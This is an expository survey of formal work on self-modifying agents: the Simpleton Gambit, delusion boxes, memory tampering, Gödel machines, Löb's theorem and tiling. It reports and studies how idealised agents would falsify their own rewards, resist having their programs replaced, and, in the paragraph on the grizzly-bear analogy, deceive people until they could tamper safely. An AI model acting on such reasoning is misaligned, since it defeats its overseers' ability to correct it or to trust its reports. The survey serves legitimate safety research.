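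Imitation is no longer enough once the environment can read the agent's program, because the environment can then reward the agent for being simple as well as for acting simply. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Simpleton Gambit, which Heinisch later used. A trusted, Nobel Prize-winning scientist offers you an operation that will make you happy forever but as intelligent as a stone, with a small chance that it will go wrong. In the formal version, the agent gets maximal utility for becoming a program that always takes action 0 and always names itself as its successor.

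The reward-seeker accepts if it is confident enough that the offer is genuine. Suppose it now earns an average reward of 0.5 and assigns probability p to the offer being genuine. Accepting is worth at least p per step, since a genuine offer gives a reward of 1. Refusing is worth 0.5 per step if the offer is genuine and at most 1 if it isn't, so at most 0.5p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.5p overall. Accepting is therefore better whenever p exceeds 2/3.

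Unlike a hedonistic agent, the reward-seeker judges the offer by its present utility function, which counts only reward, and it predicts its successor's behaviour correctly. Theorem 16 doesn't rule out this choice, because percepts in the gambit depend on the agent's program, as they do in the Precommitment game. Everitt and colleagues say it is reasonable to assume that percepts don't depend on the program if the agent's internals have some integrity.

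The goal-seeker accepts the change for some goals. Suppose its goal is to see a door open, and the door opens only for a machine that runs the trivial program. The agent tries other ways of opening the door, and each failure lowers the weight of the environments in which that way would have worked. Eventually, most of the remaining weight is on environments in which only the change will open the door, so the agent switches to the trivial program.

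The knowledge-seeker accepts the change if the environment would produce complex percepts afterward but produces only simple ones without it. Once the agent has learned nearly everything it can in its present form, it can expect new information only from the change. The successor will not understand this information, but that doesn't affect the knowledge-seeker's utility, which depends only on how many hypotheses the history rules out.

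Orseau and Ring could not settle the case of the prediction-seeker. If the world becomes easy to predict only after the agent modifies itself, a prediction-seeker that already knows this does so at once. One that has to learn about its environment makes a limited number of mistakes, roughly 100 if the true environment has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. To recognise that the modification would really make the world easier to predict, it must already know its environment well, and by then it may predict well enough without the change.

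They also define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at every step where its program is the original one and 0 otherwise. It always refuses to change its program, whatever it is offered in return, because any change reduces its utility to 0.

Orseau and Ring suspect that sufficiently complex agents will accept the gambit and that agents with simpler behaviour are harder to pressure, but five agents are not much evidence for a general rule. Each agent's choice seems to depend on whether the environment can supply what its utility function counts. The environment can supply rewards and new information to a simpleton as easily as to AIXI, but it cannot supply an unchanged program to an agent that has changed its program.

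### What counts as a mistake

The gambit also undermines the usual test of a learning agent, which compares its choices with those of an agent that knows the true environment and has the same history. A learner that makes itself a simpleton at the first step passes this test automatically, because the informed agent must make the same change to share its history, and from then on both take action 0 forever.

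Orseau and Ring tried to fix the test by comparing the learner with an informed agent that takes the same actions but keeps its program. They argue that no reward-seeker can then be optimal in every environment. If it always refuses the gambit, it does badly where the offer is genuine. If it ever accepts, the offer may be false, and it may never earn a reward again because its new program can only take action 0. An ordinary learner can recover from a bad experiment unless the punishment is permanent, but this one can no longer try anything else. Orseau and Ring found no criterion without problems.

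### The delusion box

An agent in the real world can often interfere with its own sensors. Ring and Orseau represent this with a delusion box, which sits between the agent and an inner environment. Each action consists of a command to the inner environment and a small program for the box. The inner environment produces an observation, the box applies the program to it, and the agent receives the result. At first, the box passes everything through unchanged. The inner environment has no access to the box's program.

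A reward-seeker can program the box to replace every reward with 1. Let P be the probability it assigns to the existence of the box, and let r be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Averaged over the steps that count,

value of using the box ≥ P × 1

value of not using it ≤ P × r + (1 − P) × 1 = 1 − P(1 − r)

Using the box is certainly better when P > 1 − P(1 − r), or equivalently P > 1/(2 − r). With r = 0.5, the threshold is 2/3, as in the Simpleton Gambit. An agent that already earns 0.9 honestly needs to be about 91% sure, because it has less to gain.

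These thresholds are upper limits. The calculation assumes that if there is no box, the agent earns nothing by trying to use it and earns the maximum by not trying. If honest behaviour instead earns 0.5 whether or not the box exists, the agent tries the box when P is greater than 1/2. If a failed attempt loses the agent no reward, any positive P is enough.

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored until P is high enough for their argument. Hibbard observes that their arguments do not depend on AIXI's particular weighting of environments, but adds that they "are not complete proofs though they are written formally".

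The goal-seeker also uses the box, because a faked success can come sooner than a real one. Suppose three percepts are enough to fake success, but actually reaching the goal takes ten steps. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so the fake is worth P × 2⁻³ and the real success is worth 2⁻¹⁰. The agent prefers the fake if P is greater than 2⁻⁷, which is about 0.8%.

The prediction-seeker programs the box to show it something predictable. Learning that some kind of box exists takes fewer errors than learning exactly how the inner environment works, so the agent will discover the box before it can predict the inner environment perfectly.

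A reward-seeker using the delusion box needs to falsify only its reward, so it can still observe what is happening around it. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their observations, so they can no longer observe the world. Ring and Orseau think this second case is closer to human drug use.

### Why the knowledge-seeker declines

The knowledge-seeker gains little from the box because it already knows what the box will show. If it programs the box to display alternating zeros and ones, every environment with a box predicts this display equally well, so seeing it eliminates none of them. If these environments have a total weight of 0.2, the agent's utility cannot rise above −0.2 while it watches the display. Observing the inner environment can eliminate all of them except those that agree with the true one. If the remaining environments have a total weight of 0.001, the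 agent's utility can rise to −0.001.

In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that an agent cannot fake knowledge by manipulating its environment, and suspected that no other non-trivial utility function has this property. A knowledge-seeking agent accepts the Simpleton Gambit because the information in that case is real.

The argument applies to an agent that already knows the true environment, and it shows only that this agent will not use the box consistently. Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to behave the same way. Orseau later proved in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* that a learning version eventually behaves optimally for a certain class of horizon functions.

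Randomness causes a further problem. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives two conditions under which a knowledge-seeker may prefer the real world: the box's programs cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability, and the agent cannot already predict its environment. A box that produced pure noise would give the agent an endless supply of unpredictable percepts. Orseau told Muehlhauser that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments, and that in random ones it might stare at a detuned television for ever. He described a new version, developed with Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, that also handles random environments without this defect.

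Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard objects that its utility function and time weighting are very specialised, while designers need a way to prevent delusion in agents with many different goals. An agent whose only goal is to learn about the world would not necessarily do anything its designers wanted.

### When the environment can write the program

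In the last part of their paper, Ring and Orseau store the agent's program inside the environment, which can overwrite it at any step. The agent still proposes its next program, but the environment determines which one it gets. A hypothetical, infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs that program, though Orseau and Ring dropped this arrangement in later work. An agent can now die by being replaced with another program, whereas death in the earlier theorems meant the end of percepts.

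The delusion box gives a reward-seeker a strong reason to prevent this. Suppose, as a special case, that only two programs are possible, the reward-seeker and a simpleton that always sets the box to show a reward of 0. The reward-seeker can read all the information it needs, including the true reward, in a part of the percept that it does not falsify.

While the reward-seeker's program is in place, it sets the box to show a reward of 1. If the environment installs the simpleton, the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 at exactly those steps where the original program is in place, which matches the survival agent's utility function. Both agents also count the next m steps equally, so in this special case the optimal reward-seeker behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent. The inner environment's rewards now affect the reward-seeker's choices only as information about how to stay intact.

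Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect a learning reward-seeker to behave the same way in the long run, but they do not prove this. The equivalence also depends on what the simpleton does. If the simpleton left the box showing a reward of 1, the reward-seeker would lose nothing by being replaced, while a survival agent would still resist. This is why the two agents differ in the Simpleton Gambit, which the reward-seeker accepts because a simpleton will receive the rewards.

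*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a similar argument informally. It compares an AI to a grizzly bear that does tricks for fish until it realises that it can take the fish. A capable reward-seeker that understands how its computer stores rewards could conclude that it needs only to write a high number into the right memory location. Even the possibility of doing this later would give it reasons to preserve itself and to deceive people until it had enough power to tamper safely. Ring and Orseau's special case supports the claim about self-preservation, provided that the agent would lose its rewards if it were replaced, but it does not address deception because their model contains no people to deceive.

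The other agents face harder choices. A goal-seeker that blinds itself with the box cannot see threats to its program. Ring and Orseau think it will probably either pursue its goal honestly or first find a safe state, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box for as long as it needs. The prediction-seeker has to look at the inner environment to protect itself, but each look may cause prediction errors.

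The knowledge-seeker also protects its program, because it needs its intelligence to find new information. But it differs from a survival agent, which would be satisfied forever in a sealed room as long as its program stayed intact. The knowledge-seeker would soon have nothing left to learn there.

### Survival agents that stop exploring

A survival agent has some reason to explore, because understanding its environment helps it avoid dangers. However, Ring and Orseau describe an environment where the agent stops exploring. Action 1 is always safe, but if the agent takes action 0, the environment deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it.

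Each deletion lowers the agent's utility by one unit. Once the agent gives enough weight to the hypothesis that action 0 always causes a deletion, it never takes action 0 again. If the environment later changes so that action 0 becomes harmless, or even starts to reveal an avoidable danger, the agent will not find out.

The argument follows an earlier proof that AIXI stops exploring in some environments, with the deletion serving as a negative reward. The missing knowledge may be what a survival agent needs to survive.

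### Memory that the environment can alter

AIXI bases each action on the complete history, which a real machine has to store somewhere. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring let the environment alter this record but not the agent's program. They proved three theorems about the resulting agents and argued informally for several other claims.

The first theorem shows that an agent can sometimes detect a forged history. If its policy is deterministic, it can calculate what it would have done at each point in the record. If the record shows it pressing the blue button where its policy would have pressed the red one, the record is false.

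By the second theorem, an environment can also alter the record repeatedly without leaving any such inconsistency. Suppose that after every ten steps, it erases the last five from the record, changes the last remaining observation and continues from there. Every action in the record is still one that the policy would have chosen. After 100 steps, the agent remembers only about 50. The environment remembers all 100, so it can learn how the agent reacts to different observations while the agent forgets the tests.

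A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps. But Orseau and Ring argue that some environments can still deceive a prediction-seeker or a reward-seeker indefinitely, because the agent's behaviour eventually becomes predictable. For example, an environment could prepare two histories, one with every observation 0 and one with every observation 1. Once the environment can calculate what the agent would do in each, it can switch the agent's memory between them at every step. Both histories have the right length and contain the right actions.

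The agent might try to encrypt its record, but this requires an environment that lets it write to its own memory. The knowledge-seeking agent seems harder to deceive because nobody can consistently predict its actions. Orseau and Ring argue that an environment can forge the agent's history only a finite number of times without detection. They add that one would still have to rule out a simple transformation that turns a true history into a consistent false one.

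The third theorem concerns an environment in which a reward-seeker has to act at random to earn anything. The agent chooses between two actions. After the first step, the environment sets the agent's memory to a fixed state that records a reward of 0. The environment then stores which action the agent takes at the second step. From the third step on, the agent gets a reward of 1 if it takes the other action. If it repeats its action from the second step, it gets no reward, and the environment resets its memory to the same fixed state.

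A deterministic agent always does the same thing in the same memory state. It therefore repeats its second action at every later step and never earns a reward. An agent that tosses a fair coin chooses the other action half the time, so its average reward is 1/2. (With n actions the average is 1 − 1/n. Orseau and Ring give 1/n, which is right only for two.)

In the standard model, by contrast, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one. An agent with a complete history could see that its last action had earned nothing and try the other action. In the altered-memory model, the agent cannot tell the third step from the thousandth, so it can vary its actions only by choosing at random.

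Orseau and Ring also tried to define an agent that knows its memory may be false. Such an agent doesn't know how many steps have passed or what it did in them. To judge which environment it is in, it has to estimate how likely each environment was to produce its present memory, which depends on its past actions. But it chose those actions by the same kind of reasoning, and each choice depended on what it expected to do later, so the calculation never ends. Orseau and Ring avoid this by averaging over every sequence of actions the agent could have taken, and they give less weight to later times to keep the sums finite. They concede that there may be no single correct way to assign these probabilities.

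### Falsified inputs and changed rules

A delusion box changes an agent's percepts but leaves its program and utility function the same, so an agent that uses one has not modified itself. The inner environment and the box together form an ordinary environment, so the standard model can represent them, and AIXI's planning formula correctly predicts the rewards that the box will produce.

Theorem 16 protects the agent's utility function from replacement, but if that function counts the rewards the agent receives, the agent can satisfy it with false rewards. The realistic chess player will not replace its utility function, but it would type any command that made the interface report a win after every move. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine would also use the box.

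*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) expresses this kind of tampering as r = d(ř), where ř is the reward that the designers' utility function assigns to the true state of the world, r is the reward the agent observes, and d is the distortion. An accurate sensor gives r = ř, while a sensor stuck at 1 gives r = 1 whatever the true state is.

In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues draw a related distinction between tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs. In one of their hypothetical examples, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. The car's reward function still rewards arrival, but now calculates the reward from a false position.

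Hibbard's remedy is to define utility by what the agent believes about the world instead of what it observes. The agent learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then evaluates the state of the world according to that model. Its actions matter because an agent that remembers switching on a delusion box can infer that its later observations are false. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, who are out of sight while he writes. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges their happiness by that belief. A film of happy dogs would not change his judgement, because he would know it was a film.

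Hibbard supports this proposal with two worked examples but does not prove that it prevents delusion in general. Before the agent has learned its model, designers also have to specify what it should care about. They might describe a person by name, address and photographs, and rely on the agent to find something in its model that matches. If nothing matches, the agent has no goal to pursue.

Altering an agent's memory leaves its rule the same, but the machine then applies the rule to a false history, so the next action may differ from the one the rule would give for the true history. This is different from both a delusion box and a rewritten program. The standard model cannot represent an altered memory, because its policies always receive the true history of actions and percepts.

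Orseau told Muehlhauser that the traditional framework is quite safe as long as the robot's skull is unbreakable and nothing outside, such as heat or magnetic waves, can affect its brain.

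## Requiring a proof before each change

A machine may rewrite its own program even if nothing outside the machine can reach that program. Theorem 16 assumes that the agent knows how each possible successor would behave, but a real program could be mistaken about this. A cautious designer might therefore require the program to prove that a change is an improvement before accepting it.

### How the Gödel machine works

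*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the best-known design of this kind, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. Like other fixed-channel agents, the machine has an input and an output, but its program is in the same storage as its working data, so the program can overwrite itself. The environment cannot overwrite the program because it only supplies input, and only when the program requests it.

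The initial program has two parts. One chooses the machine's actions and can be any standard learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs about the machine's own future.

The search starts from axioms that the designers store in the program. Some describe the machine by stating how each hardware instruction changes the storage and what the storage contained at the start, including the program. The program can contain this description of itself without circularity because a program can output its own code. Other axioms state what the designers assume about the environment, which inputs count as rewards, and what resources each instruction and output uses. The remaining axioms cover arithmetic, probability and the utility function, which might be the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

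Listing all proofs in order of length would take far too long, so the searcher runs small programs that construct proofs. Each program has a starting probability, which is higher for shorter programs, and gets computing time in proportion to it. For example, a program with probability 1/8 runs for one step in the third round of the search, two steps in the fourth and four in the fifth. Short programs can construct long proofs that have a simple structure, so the search finds these proofs fairly early.

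These small programs can also propose a replacement for the machine's whole program. The machine installs the replacement only if it finds a proof of a "target theorem", which has the form

u(state at time t₁, with switchbit = 1) > u(state at time t₁, with switchbit = 0)

Here u is the utility function, and the switchbit is a single bit in the machine's storage. If it is 1, the replacement takes over, and if it is 0, the present program keeps running and searching for other replacements. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking the theorem and switching take time.

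Once the machine proves a target theorem, a fixed routine checks that t₁ has not passed, sets the switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ is over, and starts the replacement. The replacement can rewrite nearly everything in storage, including the proof searcher.

Unlike AIXI and the agents of Everitt and colleagues, the Gödel machine can value speed, because its utility function counts the cost of computation. Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers, in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, get a similar result by letting the environment keep moving while the agent computes, so that finding the same action sooner counts as self-improvement. (Their "Gödel agents" have the smallest worst-case loss over a set of environments, and need not prove anything.)

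### In what sense the rewrites are optimal

Suppose the searcher finds a replacement worth 120, while the present program would earn 100 if it never changed. If continuing to search is worth 140, because a better replacement is likely to turn up soon, the target theorem is false and the machine should keep searching. The theorem is true only if installing this replacement now is worth more than keeping the present program, counting everything that program might do later, including installing a different replacement.

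Under Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, any replacement the machine installs is worth more than waiting for the searcher to produce another. In a variant, the replacement only has to be worth at least as much as waiting (≥ instead of >), so the machine can also accept changes that do no harm.

The theorem's guarantee is relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial search method, and does not establish that the machine will find the best possible program. The machine ignores any improvement it cannot prove to be one. Even if a shortcut has worked in a million past cases, the machine can't adopt it unless its axioms allow a proof that the expected benefit is positive. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, humans cannot do much either. But engineers regularly adopt changes they have only tested. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and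 colleagues, approximates Schmidhuber's design with coding agents that do the same.

The theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they do not lead to a contradiction. It actually needs them to be sound, meaning that everything they prove is true, because a consistent system can still prove falsehoods. For example, if ordinary arithmetic is consistent, adding the false axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent does not create a contradiction. A designer may be confident that the system is sound, but the machine has difficulty using that assumption in its own proofs.

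### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system, a set of axioms and rules of inference, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. One might expect T to prove, for any statement φ, "if T proves φ, then φ is true". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T can prove this only for statements that it already proves:

If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

The result follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", and let T′ be T with "not φ" added as an axiom. T′ proves that T does not prove φ, since otherwise φ would be true, contradicting the new axiom. T′ is inconsistent only if T proves φ, so T′ also proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T′ must then be inconsistent, and so T proves φ.

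If T could prove that everything it proves is true, it could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove 0 = 1, so a consistent system cannot prove its own soundness.

Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the effect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses Andrew Critch's bounded version of the theorem. Suppose a system can prove, for every large enough number k, that a certain statement about k is true if it has a proof of length at most k. Then the system proves the statement within that length for every k above some threshold. This can be useful in games between programs. If two programs each cooperate when they find a short enough proof that the other will cooperate, both cooperate, provided they search far enough.

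### A parent that cannot approve its child

AIXI does not face this problem because its planning formula assumes that its later choices will be good. An agent that treats its successor as an ordinary part of the world has to justify that assumption.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies a simple agent in a setting based on Orseau and Ring's later model of embedded agents. The agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. It follows a suggestion only if it comes with a proof, in a formal system T, that the suggestion is at least as good as the fallback. If T is sound, the agent never does worse than its fallback.

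Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and the agent's fallback is worth 0.5. One suggestion is to install a child of the same design, which also uses T but has a fallback worth 0.6. If the child's proofs are reliable, installing it is worth at least 0.6, so the parent should accept.

The parent can prove from the child's code that the child will either use its fallback or follow a suggestion that T proves to be at least as good. To conclude that the child will get at least 0.6, the parent also needs to know that any suggestion T proves to be good enough is in fact good enough. It needs this for suggestions nobody has made yet, so it cannot check the proofs one by one.

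By Löb's theorem, T can prove this step only if it already proves that every suggestion, even one worth 0, is at least as good as the child's fallback. A sound system cannot prove that, so the parent cannot show that the child will get even 0.5, and it rejects an obvious improvement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this "the Löbian obstacle" in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it is willing to create successors that share its design, as identical tiles cover a floor.

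The parent could approve the child if the child used a weaker system. Let T₀ be a standard system such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, and let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true. A parent that uses T₁ can prove that a child using T₀ will get at least 0.6. But the child cannot approve a grandchild that also uses T₀, because T₀ cannot prove its own soundness. Each generation would therefore need a weaker system than the one before it.

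### Systems that do not run out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's simplest remedy is to start with a stronger theory. T₂ adds to T₁ the axiom that T₁ is sound, T₃ does the same for T₂, and so on. An agent that starts with T₇ can approve a child with T₆, which can approve a grandchild with T₅. After seven rewrites, the last generation has T₀ and cannot use the same argument again. Each generation can also prove less than its parent, so it may have to reject suggestions that its parent would have accepted.

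Fallenstein and Soares consider an infinite sequence of systems more promising. In an earlier report, Fallenstein had constructed one in which every system is sound and can prove that the next is reliable for a certain class of statements. An agent using these systems can approve rewrites indefinitely because, although each system proves something that the next does not, the sequence never ends.

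The drawback is that this restricts goals. The statements must have the form "some checkable condition holds at every time", such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world" for all t. If such a statement is false, it fails at some definite time. Fallenstein and Soares show how to put a comparison of expected utilities into this form if the utilities are discounted and computable. "Someone will eventually press the button" does not have this form, because it cannot be refuted by waiting for any finite time.

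*Tiling Agents* discusses a third remedy, parametric polymorphism, which also comes from Fallenstein. It lets every generation use the same system, which contains a symbol κ for an unspecified natural number. Under an added axiom, if κ is greater than 0, whatever the system proves about κ is true of κ − 1. To show that there will be no disaster in the next κ steps, the agent checks the first step itself and uses the axiom to trust its successor for the remaining κ − 1. The axiom doesn't apply when κ is 0, but it isn't needed then because there are no steps left to check.

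The agent never learns anything about the value of κ, so it can always create another agent like itself. *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* gives this answer to the worry that the method only hides a countdown and that some generation will find that κ has run out. Someone who accepts the system for every value of κ can conclude that there will never be a disaster. But the agent itself has only proved safety for κ steps, and the method does not work for a goal that some generation must achieve, since such a goal still requires something when κ is 0.

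### The procrastination paradox

If a designer adds the missing axiom and lets the agent assume that its own system is sound, the system becomes inconsistent by Gödel's theorem. Fallenstein and Soares use a simple example to show what can go wrong in practice.

An agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. At each step, it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its program stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Since it trusts its successor's proofs, it concludes that waiting is fine. Every later successor reasons the same way, so no one ever presses the button.

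The agent calculates that pressing is worth 1 and that waiting is worth whatever its successor's choice is worth. The successor presses by default and does something else only if it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good. If the agent trusts that proof, waiting is also worth 1. Each generation relies on the next one's proof, and none of them presses.

Lattimore and Hutter's agent with the growing reward also waited forever, but it did so because its discounting kept changing its preferences. Here the agent's preferences never change, and its only mistake is in how it predicts its successors.

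An agent that uses ZFC without the extra axiom can't complete the argument, so it presses the button, which is the right choice. The obstacle that makes an agent refuse a good successor also keeps it from trusting a useless one, so a remedy must remove the first effect and keep the second. Replacing proofs with probabilities is not enough by itself. Fallenstein found almost the same paradox in a system that Paul Christiano and colleagues designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle by using probabilities.

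### Does the obstacle apply to the Gödel machine?

Fallenstein and Soares argue that a Gödel machine runs into a problem when it considers installing another Gödel machine with the same axioms. It would have to trust the proofs that its successor will find later, and its own axioms do not allow this.

The other reason is that if the machine keeps its present program, it will go on searching for proofs and may install whatever it finds. If its axioms were inconsistent, it could prove any target theorem, and by luck it might install the best possible program. The machine cannot rule this out, because it cannot prove that its axioms are consistent. It is therefore hard to prove that switching now is better than not switching. The agent with the fixed fallback doesn't have this problem, because the value of doing nothing does not depend on any proof.

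Schmidhuber holds that some target theorems have short proofs, and gives an example to which neither objection seems to apply. The machine's initial program is AIXItl, which earns nothing until it completes a very long set-up phase. Pressing a lever repeatedly would earn the maximum reward from the start. Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and the maximum reward is 1 per step. A program that only presses the lever earns 1,000. Staying with AIXItl wastes at least one more step, so it earns at most 999, whatever the searcher might install later. The proof requires no trust in future proofs, because the new program does not search for any.

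The example depends on the lever giving the maximum reward. Suppose the lever gives 0.9 per step, and a combination lock would give 1 per step to a machine that enters the right code. Pressing the lever is now worth 900. If the machine's axioms were inconsistent, a faulty proof might lead it to install a program that happens to contain the code and earn up to 999. To prove that switching to the lever is better, the machine would have to rule out this possibility.

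Schmidhuber also suggests that it may be easy to prove the benefit of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. This case looks much harder. A faster searcher installs later programs sooner, which helps only if those programs are good, so the machine again has to rely on its own later proofs.

Both views therefore seem right, but about different rewrites. A Gödel machine can sometimes prove that it should adopt a simple program with a known payoff. The obstacle affects rewrites that leave the machine able to improve itself further, which were the main purpose of the design.

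### Trust from outside the system

Some critics think the obstacle comes from asking too much of the formal system. According to *Escaping the Loebian Obstacle*, any agent that acts on its own proofs already believes its logic is sound, even though it cannot prove this. The same belief applies to proofs by other agents, so the agent should expect the conclusion of any valid proof it encounters to be true.

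This works well for a proof the agent can see. But a parent has to decide whether to approve its child before the child's proofs exist, so it needs to reason from "the child will have a proof" to "the child will be right". If the parent uses its belief in soundness only as a last step, outside the formal system, it can approve a child that relies on formal proofs alone, as T₁ could approve T₀. If the child also relies on the outside belief, the parent has to trust that belief as well, and the original difficulty returns.

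A designer could instead keep one level of the agent fixed. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for research on tiling, suggested leaving the learning algorithm's top level unchanged and letting everything beneath it become very capable. The designer would then not need to prove anything about replacing the top level. The virtual machine in Botworld had the same trade-off, since the old decision rule always came back but could never improve. A fixed checker also has limits. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no checker with bounded resources can guarantee that a continually changing system will behave correctly for all time.

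### Proving that a proof will exist

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) shows how a program can accept an exact copy of itself as its successor without stronger axioms. The program must answer two kinds of question: whether it would like some chocolate, and whether it accepts a given program as its successor. The designer wants every program in the chain of successors to take the chocolate.

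The obvious rule is to accept a successor if T proves that the successor and all its descendants will take the chocolate. Löb's theorem implies that a program with this rule cannot accept itself.

Payor changes what the program has to prove. A program now counts as good if it takes the chocolate and, for every successor it accepts, T proves that the successor is good. The new program takes the chocolate and accepts exactly those successors that T proves to be good, so it is itself good. T can prove this, and the program therefore accepts its own copy.

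Anyone who trusts T can follow the chain from one generation to the next and conclude that every generation will take the chocolate, but the program itself concludes only that every successor will come with a proof.

The new program accepts every successor that the old rule would have accepted, and the old program itself. But it rejects some harmless variants, such as a program that accepts a successor when T proves that there is a proof that the successor is good. Payor calls the method brittle and notes that someone had proposed the idea 13 years earlier.

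The method works for chocolate because every generation has to do something, but it would fail for the procrastinator's button. Suppose we call a program good if it presses the button or hands the task to a successor that T proves to be good. A program that always hands the task to an exact copy is then good if T proves it is good. By Löb's theorem, T does prove it is good, so the rule would allow a chain of programs that never press the button.

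### Agents that estimate instead of proving

*Tiling Agents* required agents to prove that their actions meet a standard. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, which suggested that expected utility maximisers might tile more easily. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport give what they call mathematical sketches of such results. In their terms, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self, given a particular set of possible modifications.

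Their agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it made its latest observation. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. An agent that uses causal decision theory would refuse to pay after seeing heads, because paying then only loses money. Before the toss, it would therefore want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. An updateless agent would already pay, so it doesn't need the rewrite.

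One version of the theory, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues prove that it never strictly prefers a policy that modifies itself if utility depends only on what the agent ends up doing. For any policy with self-modification, another policy does the same things without it and is equally good, so the result allows ties, as Hibbard's proposition does. The proof does not cover the Precommitment game, because Omega rewards the contents of the registers there.

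Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions in one calculation, so no part of it has to trust another. They want to satisfy what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do.

An earlier version, UDT 1.0, chooses each action separately and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it will choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects its second choice to be red with probability 0.8, pressing red first is worth $4 on average and pressing green first is worth $2, so it presses red. It would get $10 if it could press green and also force its later self to press green, so it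 has a reason to modify itself.

The main theorem assumes that such coordination problems do not arise. The proof compares a self-modification that forces a later action with pretending to make the modification. A fairness assumption makes the modification worth as much as pretending and then taking the same action voluntarily. That action cannot be better than the best later action. The agent knows that it will choose its later action by maximising expected utility, and assumes that this choice will be worth at least as much as the best one. The modification therefore has no advantage over leaving the later choice open.

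The theorem barely meets the Vingean principle, because the agent does not need to know which action it will choose later. Demski and colleagues compare its assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The theorem also allows only modifications that fix the agent's response to a single observation, and such a modification cannot force another modification. Demski and colleagues expect future theorems to relax this limit but not remove it, because an agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change is good when, at any finite time, some of its consequences are still to come.

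*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* replaces the chess-move assumption with a weaker one, that the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by at most ε. A modification can then look better than the best alternative by at most ε. The paper also proves that if the agent faces the same decision repeatedly and learns from the rewards, the average apparent advantage of modifying itself tends to zero, even if its initial estimates are inaccurate.

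This version keeps the limit on modifications and adds assumptions about the structure of the decision. One is that the agent's truly best action is not a self-modification, which is close to what the theorem is meant to show. Another is that learning one of the agent's choices doesn't change the probabilities of the other, and the paper offers ways to replace this assumption.

An average that tends to zero also allows rare mistakes. Suppose self-modification looks better by 1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and has no apparent advantage in any other round. After 10,000 rounds the average apparent advantage is 100/10,000, or 0.01, and it continues toward zero even though these rounds keep occurring. If the agent makes a permanent change in one of them, the theorem no longer applies to its successor.

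## Self-improvement with limited computation

A designer who wants a machine to improve itself usually wants it to reason better or faster on the computer it has. AIXI cannot model this because its reasoning takes no time or memory and already finds the best action at every step. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* therefore presents Hibbard's result, that an optimal agent keeps its policy, as one about fixed-channel agents with unlimited resources.

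The same assumption makes AIXI useless as a design for a real agent. Orseau and Ring point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) that an agent built this way "would compute forever, never taking any action at all".

### A program that writes its successor

Orseau and Ring start from bounded optimality, which Stuart Russell defined in 1995. The designer looks for the best program a particular machine can run, rather than the best action. The machine runs the program for a fixed time at each step, perhaps 0.01 seconds, and takes a default action if the program has not produced one by then. A program that finds a good action in time therefore does better than one that finds a perfect action too late.

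In section 4 of their paper, Orseau and Ring add self-modification. Their agent is a program with c computing steps per interaction and l bits of memory, which have to hold both its code and its data. It receives the latest observation o and outputs an action a together with the program π′ that will run next, which must obey the same limits. After a history h, the value of a program π is

V(π, h) = Σ π(a, π′ | o) × Σ ρ(o′ | h, a) × [γₜ u(hao′) + V(π′, hao′)]

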